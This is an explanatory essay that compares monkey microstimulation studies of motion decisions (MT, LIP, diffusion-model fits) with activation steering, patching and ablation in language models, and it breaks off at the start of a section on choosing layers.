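# Choosing where to intervene inside a language model: lessons from brain microstimulation

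## What do brain microstimulation and activation interventions have in common?

Microstimulation is a neuroscience method for making a small group of neurons fire. While an animal does a task, an experimenter passes a train of weak current pulses through a fine metal electrode in its brain. In studies of monkeys' perceptual decisions, the current is usually between 5 and 80 microamperes (µA). An activation intervention is any deliberate change to the internal activity of an artificial neural network while it runs. In a language model, that means altering some of the numbers the model computes between taking in a text and predicting the next word.

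Both methods require a researcher to choose where to intervene, how strongly, when, and what to compare the result with. Neuroscientists have worked on these choices since about 1990, and language model researchers have begun to study their experience. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compared the two fields and found the same gaps in reasoning in both. A system can contain information it doesn't use, and a component can affect behavior without doing the job that researchers ascribe to it.

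### The random-dot task

Much of the evidence on microstimulation and decisions comes from a single task, which *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes. A rhesus monkey looks at a point on a screen while a circular patch of dots appears off to one side. Each dot lasts a brief moment before a partner dot replaces it. The patch flickers like television static if every partner lands at a random place, but drifts in one direction if every partner lands at the same small distance and angle from the dot it replaces. After one or two seconds the dots disappear and two small lights come on, one for each of two opposite directions. The monkey answers by moving its eyes to one of the lights, and gets a drop of liquid if it is correct.

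Motion coherence is the percentage of dots that move together, and it measures the strength of the evidence. At 50% the direction is obvious, while at a few percent the monkey is often guessing. At 0% no answer is right, so experimenters reward the monkey at random, on half of such trials in the version of the task used in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*.

The neurons of interest are in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons fire more for some directions of motion than for others. A neuron's tuning is how its activity depends on a property of the input, and its preferred direction is the direction of motion that makes it fire most. Neighboring MT neurons are arranged in columns that run through the cortex, and those in the same column share a preferred direction. Before each session, Newsome and colleagues measured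 the tuning of the neurons at the electrode tip. They then placed the dots in the part of the visual field to which those neurons respond and moved them in either the preferred direction or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they applied a 10 µA current at 200 pulses per second for as long as the dots were visible.

### Bias and sensitivity

To measure the current's effect, researchers plot the share of choices for the preferred direction against motion coherence. Coherence is positive when the dots move in the preferred direction and negative when they move the other way. The resulting S-shaped curve is called the psychometric function. An intervention can shift the curve sideways or change its slope.

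Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, separate the two with a logistic model. They used light to silence neurons instead of current to excite them, but the model suits any intervention that is present on some trials and absent on others:

$$P_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-Q}}, \qquad Q = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 I + \beta_3 C I$$

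Here $P_{\text{pref}}$ is the probability of choosing the preferred direction, $Q$ is the log-odds of that choice, $C$ is the signed coherence, and $I$ is 1 on trials with the intervention and 0 on the rest. The slope $\beta_1$ measures how strongly choices follow the evidence. When $\beta_3$ is zero, $Q$ on intervention trials equals $\beta_0 + \beta_1(C + \beta_2/\beta_1)$, so the intervention has exactly the same effect as adding $\beta_2/\beta_1$ percentage points of coherence to the display. This is a pure bias, which moves the curve sideways without changing its shape. A negative $\beta_3$ flattens the curve, which means the monkey has become less sensitive to the dots.

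Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Take $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = 0.1$.

| Coherence | No intervention | Bias ($\beta_2 = 1$) | Lost sensitivity ($\beta_3 = -0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | 95% preferred | 98% | 82% |
| 0% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| −30% | 5% | 12% | 18% |

In the bottom row, both interventions produce more choices for the preferred direction. A researcher who tested only strong motion in the opposite direction would conclude that both had pushed the monkey toward the preferred direction, but the second only made the monkey worse at the task. The researcher would need to measure the rest of the curve to tell the two interventions apart.

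Both patterns occur in real data. Newsome and colleagues found a leftward shift equal to 7.7% added coherence at one MT site and 20.1% at another. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (DeAngelis and Newsome, 2004) describes a site where the shift reached 38.7% with no detectable change in slope, and a null site where the current changed neither. Sensitivity drops when the current is too strong. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of such experiments, reports that raising the MT current from 10 to 80 µA abolished the directional bias and made the monkeys perform worse overall.

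### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer takes them as input and adds its output to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models toward several values at once, writes the vector at layer $\ell$ as $h_\ell$. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, each vector has 1,600 entries.

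In each layer, many attention heads work in parallel to bring information from other positions in the text to the current one. Each head has its own learned rule for which positions matter. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In models of this type, attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so a change at one token can affect later layers at that position and at the positions after it, but nothing at earlier positions.

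An activation is any of the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. To specify a site in a model, a researcher has to give a layer, a component (such as the residual stream or one attention head) and a token position.

### Steering, patching and ablation

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activation at a site:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering vector $v$ sets the direction of the change to the activations, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets its size. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, built a steering vector from as little as one pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording. They then added a multiple of the difference at the same layer while the model continued a different text.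 Given an opening about hating someone, the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with a declaration of affection. Most later work replaces the single pair with averages over many examples. In *VIAS*, for instance, $v$ is the mean activation on responses that comply with a value minus the mean on responses that do not.

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of adding to it. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then copies the activation at the country's name from the Italian run into the French one. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activation contained something about the country that later layers use. Patching is equivalent to adding the difference between the two activations with $\alpha = 1$, so it is steering with a vector specific to one pair of inputs.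 Patching has no strength to tune, and the inserted activation is one the model produced, though on another text.

Ablation removes something. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes several ways of doing so: setting a component's output to zero, replacing it with its average over many texts, or replacing it with the value it took on some other input. Setting it to zero is the crudest of these, since a zero may be a value that the component never has in normal operation. Researchers can also ablate a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. The formula in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that separates one language from another inside a model, is

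$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)^\top d\big)\, d$$

where $d$ is a vector of length one and $\mu$ is the average activation. The term in the large brackets measures how far $h$ lies from the average along $d$. Subtracting that amount of $d$ brings the activation back to average in this one respect.

Of the three, steering most resembles microstimulation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares ablation to the study of brain lesions, whether natural or made by an experimenter. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds temporary methods, such as magnetic pulses through the skull or light that silences neurons. Fetsch and colleagues note that exciting neurons tests whether their activity is sufficient to drive a behavior, while testing whether it is necessary requires removing that activity. Researchers have done both in MT. Newsome and colleagues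 report that a chemical lesion there raised the coherence a monkey needed to judge direction by a factor of 3 to 8 the next day, but did not change its ability to see faint stationary gratings. Patching has hardly any counterpart in the brain, because nobody can record the state of a whole cortical area on one trial and impose it on another.

### The correspondence, term by term

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations at one site to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true. Its accuracy shows how much information the site holds about that property, much as tuning does for a neuron.

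| Brain | Language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode position | Layer, component and token position | A layer is a stage of processing, closer to a whole brain area than to a point in tissue |
| Current in µA | Coefficient $\alpha$ | The effect of $\alpha$ depends on the length of $v$ |
| Timing of the pulses within a trial | Token position where the change applies | A later token can draw directly on any earlier one through attention |
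| Tuning of the neurons near the tip | Accuracy of a probe at the site | A probe combines all the numbers at a site in whatever way works best |
| Interleaved trials without current | The same prompt with $\alpha = 0$ | The model's comparison uses the identical input |
| Shift of the psychometric function | Change in the log-odds of an answer | A model gives its probabilities outright; a monkey gives one choice per trial |

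Token position appears in two rows because it corresponds partly to place and partly to time. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so a position within the prompt resembles a location. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, so positions in the answer resemble successive moments in an experimental trial.

Ten microamperes is the same current in every laboratory, but the strength of an intervention with $\alpha = 10$ depends on the length of the steering vector $v$. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study that steers a model at layer 40, $v$ has length one, so $\alpha$ is the length of $\alpha v$. In *Steering the Language Axis*, $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 30 and multiplies the average distance between two languages along the chosen direction. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference between two prompts, usually by less than 15. To compare strengths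 across such studies, we need the length of $\alpha v$, preferably relative to the length of the activation it changes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A researcher can read every activation in a model before and after an intervention, including at every site downstream, but can see very little of what current does in a brain. Fetsch and colleagues point out that the pulses create voltage artifacts, which make it hard to record nearby neurons during stimulation. Current can also send spikes backward along axons, or suppress some neurons while exciting others. Researchers also have to guess at part of the layout of the tissue they stimulate. Newsome and colleagues could measure tuning only along the electrode's path, and did not know how the preferred direction changed 50 micrometers to either side.

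Model runs also repeat exactly or almost exactly, whereas a monkey's responses vary from trial to trial. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so that any difference between two outputs comes from $\alpha$ alone. However, the same weights can behave slightly differently on different serving software, and the study's run at $\alpha = 0$ also serves as a check for such drift. The lack of variability becomes a problem when researchers simulate microstimulation in an artificial network, as in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025). The simulated visual system had no trial-to-trial variability, so the researchers had to pool 30 image sequences for each site to get smooth psychometric curves.

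Brains also change with repeated stimulation, whereas a model's weights stay fixed from one run to the next. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment in which monkeys learned, over thousands of stimulation trials, to detect currents of only 6 to 10 µA in primary visual cortex. As they improved, they became worse at detecting real visual stimuli in the matching part of the visual field. Retraining on the visual task reversed both changes.

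The largest difference is what the experimenter can choose. In a model, the experimenter can add any direction $v$ in a space of thousands of dimensions, with either sign. With an electrode, the experimenter chooses only a location, and the current excites whatever lies near the tip. Newsome and colleagues used an estimate that a 10 µA current directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometers. This works in MT because neurons with similar tuning are grouped in columns. The team stimulated only where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometers of electrode travel, so most of the neurons they excited would have had similar tuning. Where neurons with different tuning are intermingled, the same current would push in many directions at once.

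A standard transformer has no such spatial layout. Entry 700 of the residual stream is no closer to entry 701 than to entry 12. To simulate an electrode, *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* had to use a network whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex, so that the effect could depend on distance from the tip. A steering vector can point in any direction, without the anatomical constraint that limits an electrode to groups of neighboring neurons. That freedom makes it easy to push a model off-manifold, into a pattern of activity that it does not produce in ordinary operation.

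### Why recording is not enough

Intervening is difficult and, in animals, invasive, so it has to be justified by what it adds to careful recording. In MT, recordings alone showed that many neurons were about as sensitive to the direction of the dots as the monkey was. Newsome and colleagues calculated how well an ideal observer could judge the direction from the spikes of one neuron and a hypothetical partner with the opposite preference. For one neuron, the observer's threshold, the coherence needed to be right 82% of the time, would have been 4.4%, while the monkey's was 6.1% on the same trials. Of 60 neurons, 76% had thresholds within a factor of two of the monkey's.

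The information was there in ample quantity, but that does not show that the monkey used it. Cicmil and Krug mention neurons in visual cortex that are consistently tuned to a mismatch between the two eyes' images, even though this mismatch gives no coherent impression of depth. Probes have the same problem. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warns that probing supports only limited causal conclusions, and Hu and colleagues cite work showing that networks encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

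Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, trace the difficulty to randomization, which means setting a variable independently of everything else. In a recording experiment with random dots, the experimenter randomizes the dots and can therefore conclude that they affect both the neurons and the choice. The link between neurons and choice remains a correlation, because the experimenter set neither of them and the dots might affect each one separately.

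In microstimulation, the experimenter randomizes the current, so the links from current to neural activity and from current to choice are causal. Jazayeri and Afraz argue that randomization establishes only these two links. Suppose an experimenter activates, at random times, the neurons that project from area A to area B, and the animal's behavior changes. This shows that those neurons influence behavior, but not that activity in area B does, because the stimulation may have worked through another path. Current can also excite axons that pass by the electrode on their way elsewhere.

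The same argument applies to language models, with one change. Instead of randomizing, an experimenter can run the model on the same prompt with and without $\alpha v$. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so adding $\alpha v$ must have caused any difference in output on that prompt. But the experimenter still sets only the vector at the site. Suppose a researcher derives $v$ from honest and dishonest texts, and the steered model answers more honestly. Adding $v$ caused the change, but this doesn't show that the model's representation of honesty caused it. The two sets of texts may also differ in length, tone or topic, and $v$ would then contain those differences too.

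Language models allow much more searching tests than brains do of whether a system computes from the value an intervention changes. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. A probe could read this bit from the activations without error, but this proved little because the model had just written the bit out. The researchers therefore flipped the bit in the activations, left the written text unchanged, and looked at the model's next step. Under two different sets of rules, the next step followed the flipped bit on 80% and 91% of test items, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits in random directions. When they kept the edit but changed the upcoming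 move, the result changed to match, so the model was computing from the edited value and not simply being pushed toward a particular answer.

Microstimulation experiments on monkeys raise an equivalent question. The current may shift the psychometric function because it changed the motion that the monkey saw, or because it made one of the two lights more attractive to look at. The shift looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes additional experiments.

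## How did microstimulation show which brain sites influence a decision?

The first microstimulation experiments on the random-dot task measured only which light the monkey chose. Later ones also measured how long it took to choose. The response times showed that stimulating MT and stimulating the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) affect different stages of a decision, even though both shift the psychometric function sideways.

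### Choices in MT

If a monkey judges the direction of motion from the activity of its MT neurons, extra spikes from neurons that respond most to one direction, such as upward, should make it choose that direction more often. Newsome and colleagues tested this prediction at 62 sites in three monkeys. The trials ran in random order, so the monkey could not anticipate the current. Reward depended only on the dots, so a monkey that noticed the current would have gained nothing by following it.

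The current had a statistically significant effect on choices at 30 of the 62 sites (18 of 38 in one monkey, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third). At 29 of those 30 sites, it moved choices toward the preferred direction of the neurons there. If the current did nothing, a 5% threshold for significance would still produce about three such sites by chance, with shifts equally likely in either direction. The match with the preferred direction is better evidence than the number of sites, because a general disturbance, such as a distracting sensation, might change choices at many sites, but there is no reason it would match the tuning of the neurons at each one.

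The effect was also very local. In one electrode track, the preferred direction reversed within 100 micrometers. Newsome and colleagues stimulated sites 250 micrometers apart, on either side of the reversal, and biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. Cicmil and Krug add that moving the electrode by about 100 micrometers could abolish the bias.

Stimulation also had much less effect, or none, when Newsome and colleagues put the dots outside the stimulated neurons' receptive field, the part of the visual field to which those neurons respond. This counts against the idea that the current gave the monkey a general preference for one answer, since such a preference should not depend on where the dots are.

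Newsome and colleagues thought it highly probable that the current changed the sensory signal and not the motor one. They used almost any site with suitable tuning, whatever its preferred direction, so the eye movement that signaled "preferred direction" differed widely from site to site. A current that always pulled the eyes the same way would have favored the preferred direction at some sites and the opposite direction at others.

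Other laboratories have since used the same design elsewhere in visual cortex. Cicmil and Krug describe experiments in which microstimulation biased judgments of heading direction, depth, and whether an image showed a face. In each case, the judgments shifted toward what the stimulated neurons respond to most strongly.

### Equivalent coherence

To compare effects across sites, researchers express the sideways shift, $\beta_2/\beta_1$ in the logistic model, as an equivalent coherence. This is the amount of added motion that would have changed the choices as much as the current did. They can also count the extra choices of the preferred direction that the current produced. At two of Newsome and colleagues' sites, with shifts of 7.7% and 20.1%, there were 43 and 118 extra choices, respectively.

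Unlike the counts, equivalent coherence doesn't depend on how many trials the experimenter ran or how hard the trials were, but it does depend on how sensitive the monkey is to the dots. Suppose the current adds 1 to the log-odds in two monkeys. If a percentage point of coherence adds 0.1 to the log-odds in one monkey and 0.05 in the other, the equivalent coherence is 10% in the first and 20% in the second.

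Using this unit also assumes that the current acts like extra motion. A sideways shift in choices does not prove this. If it is true, adding current should change every other aspect of the decision, including how long it takes, in the same way that adding motion would.

### Reaction times in MT

In 2003, a laboratory at the University of Washington tested this by repeating the MT experiment but letting the monkey answer as soon as it was ready. The dots and the current, now only 5 µA, stopped when the monkey's eyes began to move. The reaction time was the time between the dots appearing and the start of the eye movement.

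Without any current, monkeys respond faster when the motion is stronger. If the current acts like added motion in the preferred direction, it should therefore speed up correct choices of that direction. It should also slow down correct choices of the opposite direction, because it cancels some of the motion in the display. Both things happened. At 15 of 20 sites the current significantly biased choices toward the preferred direction, and these are the averages for those 15:

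| | Monkey B (5 sites) | Monkey N (10 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent coherence, from choices | 13.7% | 27.7% |
| Equivalent coherence, from reaction times | 11.6% | 17.4% |
| Correct choices of the preferred direction | 39 ms faster | 37 ms faster |
| Correct choices of the opposite direction | 44 ms slower | 58 ms slower |

Estimates from reaction times were somewhat smaller than estimates from choices, especially in monkey N, but the two were strongly correlated across sites (a correlation of 0.97). The percentages overstate the average effect of stimulating MT because they leave out the five sites where stimulation had no significant effect on choices.

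On about a third of the trials with current, the monkey still chose the direction opposite to the one the current favored. Researchers had suspected that the current sometimes overrode the normal decision process and at other times had no influence. If so, responses on these trials should have been as fast as on trials without current. They were slower, which ruled out this account and showed that the current influenced the decision process even when it didn't change the choice.

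The same result shows that the brain counts spikes from upward-preferring MT neurons against "down" as well as for "up". The decision can be modeled as two running totals, one for upward motion and one for downward, with the monkey answering when either reaches a limit. Stimulating upward neurons made the remaining "down" answers slower than usual. If each total counted only spikes from neurons that prefer its own direction, the current would speed up the upward total and leave the downward total unchanged. The downward total would then reach the limit first only on trials when it happened to rise quickly, so the "down" answers would be faster than usual. The upward spikes are probably subtracted from the downward total after MT, because MT neurons with opposite preferences hardly inhibit one another.

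The current and the dots also together determined how hard the decision was. Without current, monkey B was slowest when the coherence was near zero. With current, both monkeys were slowest when the dots' motion opposed the current's effect and was about strong enough to cancel it. At that strength, they also chose the two directions equally often.

The current's effect did not perfectly match that of added motion. When the researchers let the slope of the psychometric function change, the current reduced it by about 16% in monkey B and 28% in monkey N. One explanation is that the current also excited some neurons with other preferences, which would add noise as well as a directional signal.

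### Current in LIP

LIP comes later in the pathway from seeing the dots to moving the eyes. Many of its neurons fire when a monkey intends to look at a particular place, called the neuron's response field. Earlier recordings in the random-dot task had shown that such a neuron's activity rises as evidence builds for the target in its response field and falls as evidence builds for the other target. The rise is steeper when the motion is stronger, but just before the eyes move, the activity reaches about the same level whatever the motion strength. A running total of evidence would behave this way if it triggered an answer on reaching a limit.

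Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) tested whether this activity helps to produce the decision. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, they stimulated 24 LIP sites, 12 in each of two monkeys, with currents of 10 to 20 µA.

The researchers chose sites by a different rule from the one used in MT. Neurons near the electrode tip had to have the same response field along at least 200 micrometers of the electrode's path, and they had to keep firing while the monkey waited to look at the remembered location of a target. The researchers placed one choice target inside the response field and the other target and the dots outside it. The current therefore excited neurons that represented a possible answer, whereas in MT it had excited neurons that represented the motion.

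The current biased choices toward the target in the response field, but only slightly. The effects on reaction time were larger in monkey B. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| Equivalent coherence, estimated from | Monkey B | Monkey S |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 2.1% (1.4 to 2.9) | 1.0% (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Faster choices of the target in the response field | 4.3% (2.0 to 6.4) | 1.7% (0.4 to 3.0) |
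| Slower choices of the other target | 7.7% (5.3 to 10.1) | 1.6% (0.3 to 2.9) |

Stimulation's most consistent effect was to slow choices of the target outside the response field, which it did at 23 of the 24 sites. It made choices of the target inside the response field more frequent at 17 sites and faster at 16. An experiment that measured only choices could easily have missed LIP's influence, and Hanks and colleagues note that earlier attempts to bias motion decisions by stimulating LIP had given inconsistent results.

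To check whether the current simply made eye movements to one side easier, Hanks and colleagues mixed in trials with a single target and no decision to make. The monkey waited for a signal and then looked at the target. Over 2,550 such trials, the current never triggered an eye movement and changed the average reaction time of 221 ms by only about 1 ms, within the margin of error. The current affected timing only when the monkey had to choose. This shows that LIP activity can influence a decision, but not that the decision depends on it.

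In monkey B, no single amount of added motion can account for the LIP results. Adding 2.1% coherence would reproduce the change in choices but not the much larger changes in reaction time. In monkey S, the three estimates overlap, so the mismatch isn't evident from that animal's data alone. It is clearer in a comparison with MT, where stimulating sites with effects on reaction time as small as those in LIP shifted choices by an average of 11.1% coherence, compared with 1.6% in LIP.

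### The diffusion model

Hanks and colleagues explained the difference with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero and changes at each time step by a random amount with variance 1 and mean $\mu = kC$, called the drift. Here $C$ is the signed coherence and $k$ measures the monkey's sensitivity. The monkey chooses one target if the total reaches an upper bound at $+A$, and the other if it reaches a lower bound at $-A$. The reaction time is the time taken to reach a bound plus a fixed delay for seeing the dots and moving the eyes.

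The probability of reaching the upper bound first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\mu A}}$$

so the log-odds of that choice are $2\mu A = 2kAC$. This is the logistic psychometric function again, with a slope of $\beta_1 = 2kA$.

A current could add to the momentary evidence, which would increase the drift at every time step. If it has the same effect as adding $\Delta C$ points of coherence, the log-odds become $2kA(C + \Delta C)$, and the psychometric function shifts sideways by $\Delta C$. Alternatively, the current could add a fixed amount to the running total, moving it closer to one bound and further from the other without changing the drift rate. Extra noise alone could not explain the results, because it would speed up both choices and favor neither.

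Hanks and colleagues fitted the model to choices and reaction times together and allowed the current to act in both ways at once. For monkey B, the only animal with data from both areas, the two effects separated cleanly:

| Area stimulated | Added to momentary evidence | Added to running total |
|---|---|---|
| MT | 9.3% coherence (7.8 to 10.8) | −1.2% of the distance to the bound (−5.3 to 2.9) |
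| LIP | 0.5% coherence (−0.5 to 1.5) | 16.9% of the distance to the bound (11.4 to 22.3) |

In each area, one of the two effects was indistinguishable from zero. The LIP results for monkey S fit the same pattern, with an offset of 4.7% of the distance to the bound and no detectable change in momentary evidence. The MT estimate for monkey B is lower than the 13.7% reported in 2003, partly because Hanks and colleagues included the sites where the current had no significant effect.

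### A worked example

When the coherence is zero, the drift is zero and the total wanders at random. Without current, the two bounds are equally far away and the monkey makes each choice half the time. If the current moves the total by $0.169A$ toward the upper bound, as in the LIP fit, the upper bound is then $0.831A$ away and the lower bound is $1.169A$ away.

With no drift, the total's average movement must be zero. The probability $P$ of reaching the upper bound therefore satisfies

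$$P \times 0.831A = (1-P) \times 1.169A$$

which gives $P = 0.5845$, or about 58%.

When the drift is zero, the mean time to reach a bound at distance $a$, on the trials when the total reaches that bound first, is $(a^2 + 2ab)/3$, where $b$ is the distance to the other bound. Without current, both distances are $A$ and the mean time is $A^2$. With the offset, the mean times are

$$\text{favored choice: } \frac{0.831^2 + 2(0.831)(1.169)}{3}A^2 = 0.88A^2$$

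$$\text{other choice: } \frac{1.169^2 + 2(0.831)(1.169)}{3}A^2 = 1.10A^2$$

The favored choice comes 12% sooner and the other choice 10% later.

An increase in drift can produce the same 58%. Setting $1/(1+e^{-2\mu A})$ equal to 0.5845 gives $\mu A = 0.171$. With equally distant bounds, the mean decision time for both choices is $(A/\mu)\tanh(\mu A) = 0.99A^2$, only 1% shorter than the $A^2$ expected with zero drift. The two interventions therefore have very different effects on decision times, even though they affect choices identically at zero coherence.

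The next table extends the calculation to other motion strengths. It uses the values Hanks and colleagues fitted to monkey B's trials without current in the LIP experiment ($A = 13.4$ and $k = 0.0056$). If each time step is a millisecond, which agrees with the measured reaction times, the mean decision time at zero coherence is $A^2$, or about 180 ms. The times exclude the fixed delay.

| Motion | Quantity | No current | Offset total | Extra drift |
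|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Favored choices | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| | Time for favored choice | 180 ms | 158 ms | 178 ms |
| | Time for other choice | 180 ms | 198 ms | 178 ms |
| 12.8% toward favored target | Favored choices | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| | Time for favored choice | 139 ms | 120 ms | 129 ms |
| 12.8% toward other target | Favored choices | 13% | 19% | 17% |
| | Time for other choice | 139 ms | 156 ms | 150 ms |

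When the dots move, extra drift also makes correct choices of the favored target faster and correct choices of the other target slower, as the 2003 experiment in MT showed. The direction of these changes alone therefore doesn't identify which stage the stimulation affected. But an offset changes reaction times more than extra drift does for the same shift in choices.

Choices alone are of little use here because the two predicted psychometric functions differ only slightly in shape. Reliably telling 19% from 17% would take roughly ten thousand trials at a single motion strength. Hanks and colleagues collected 800 to 900 trials at each site, spread over all the motion strengths. A researcher who measured only choices would see that stimulating LIP shifted the psychometric function slightly sideways, describe the effect as 2% of added coherence, and have no sign that this description was wrong.

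### Why the later area had the smaller effect

Current in LIP changed choices less than a weaker current in MT did, even though LIP is closer to the response. In the diffusion model, this is because current in MT adds a little to the momentary evidence, which enters the total at every time step, whereas current in LIP adds an offset only once. With the values fitted to monkey B's MT data ($A = 16.7$ and $k = 0.0023$), the current in MT added about 0.021 per millisecond. Over a typical zero-coherence decision of about 280 ms, this comes to 6 units, or 36% of the distance to the bound. The offset in LIP was less than half of that.

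Hanks and colleagues also predicted the size of the LIP offset. Adding 10% coherence, roughly the effect of the MT current in monkey B, raises the firing of an average MT neuron by about 5 spikes per second. They assumed that the current added the same 5 spikes per second in LIP. In recordings from this monkey, LIP activity rose by 27 spikes per second over the course of a decision, from 42 to 69, so the extra spikes would cover 5/27, or 18.5%, of the distance, compared with 16.9% in the fit.

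Hanks and colleagues did not rely much on this agreement, because nobody had measured how many spikes the current added in either area. The estimate also works less well for monkey S, where it predicts an offset of 10.5%, above the confidence interval for the fitted value (0.6% to 8.8%).

Part of the gap between MT and LIP comes from measuring the effects in units of coherence. By that measure, the current had more than four times as large an effect in MT as in LIP (9.3% against 2.1%). But in the fits, a point of coherence changed monkey B's log-odds by 0.15 during the LIP experiment and only 0.077 during the MT experiment. At zero coherence, the fitted effects of the current on the log-odds were 0.71 for MT and 0.34 for LIP, a ratio of about two to one.

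The LIP current also had a puzzling effect: it acted as a fixed offset even though it stayed on throughout the decision. If the stimulated neurons were themselves adding up their input, the extra spikes should have accumulated, as they do after stimulation in MT. The fit suggests that they did not. The adding may take place elsewhere, with LIP passing on the result, or the current may have reached too few of the neurons involved to affect the sum. The behavioral data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

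### How far to trust the model

The conclusion that MT and LIP act at different stages depends on the diffusion model being roughly right. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* (2023) explains that strategies that do not add up evidence over time can produce many of the same patterns as the diffusion model, including the usual relations between difficulty, accuracy and reaction time. The paper therefore uses tests based on the random fluctuations in the evidence within each trial, which can distinguish a monkey that sums the evidence from one that waits for a single strong moment.

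The simplest version of the model also mispredicts reaction times for some errors. Hanks and colleagues analyzed reaction times only for correct choices. In the 2003 MT experiment, when the dots moved in the preferred direction and the monkey wrongly chose the opposite one, the current made these errors 45 ms slower. With a constant drift and equally distant bounds, the model predicts faster errors, because the current increases the drift toward the preferred direction and a stronger drift shortens the mean time to both bounds. Letting the drift vary from trial to trial can correct the prediction, because errors then come mostly from trials on which the drift happened to be weak. The distinction between drift and offset still holds, but the estimates of each depend on details such as whether the drift varies.

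Later experiments also fitted choices and reaction times together. *The caudate nucleus contributes causally to decisions* (2020) applied this method to a structure deep in the brain, in a task where one answer earned a larger reward. Like the earlier work, the study notes that a change in drift and a change in the relative distance of the bounds can look alike in the psychometric function but can be told apart by reaction times.

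Microstimulation gave less clear-cut results in the subthalamic nucleus, another deep structure, than in MT or LIP. In *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, Branam, Gold and Ding (2024) stimulated 54 sites there, mostly at 50 µA. In 40 sessions, a model in which the current changed the decision process fitted better than one in which it changed nothing. Depending on the session, the current altered the drift, the starting point, the bounds, the sensitivity to motion or the fixed delay. In most sessions with an effect, it altered more than one of these.

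Recordings suggest why. Branam and colleagues found at least three kinds of neuron intermingled in this structure, each with a different pattern of activity during the task, so an electrode would excite several kinds together. In one of their example sessions, the current left the psychometric function unchanged but made both choices faster. If they had recorded only choices, they would have concluded that stimulating this site had no effect.

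### Prior and evidence in a language model

A language model that answers with a single token has no reaction time, so researchers need another second measure. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, varied the amount of evidence in the prompt. They asked a model whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a narcissist. They placed up to 128 example questions before this one, each answered as such a person would. The model answered in the same way more often as the number of examples grew, following an S-shaped curve much like a psychometric function. Adding a steering vector for the personality moved the curve sideways, so the model needed fewer examples to reach the same behavior.

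They described the results with the equation

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $P$ is the probability of an answer that fits the personality, $N$ is the number of examples, and $m$ is the strength of steering. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The equation has the same form as the logistic model for microstimulation, with examples in place of coherence and steering in place of current. It gives an equivalent of equivalent coherence: the number of extra examples that would change the answers as much as steering does.

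Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior, meaning how strongly it leans toward the personality before it sees any examples. In the diffusion model, this corresponds to an offset, as in LIP. If steering instead made each example count for more, its effect on the log-odds would grow with the number of examples, just as the effect of extra drift grows over time. Their equation has no term for such growth, yet its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. This favors an offset, although any growth would be hard to detect with many examples because the probabilities were already close to their maximum.

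## How do researchers choose the layer and component to intervene on?

The neuroscientists who stimulated MT and LIP knew from recordings what each area responds to, and could check the neurons' tuning at each site. Researchers have no such map when they start on a language model. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers with 25 attention heads in each, so a researcher who has decided to steer one head must choose among 1,200.

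Researchers narrow the choice in four main ways. They steer at each layer in turn and keep the one that works best. They compare activations on two kinds of text to find where they differ most. They patch one component at a time and see which ones change the answer. For behaviors that show only in long responses, they use an extension of patching called Generative Causal Mediation.

### Sweeping over layers

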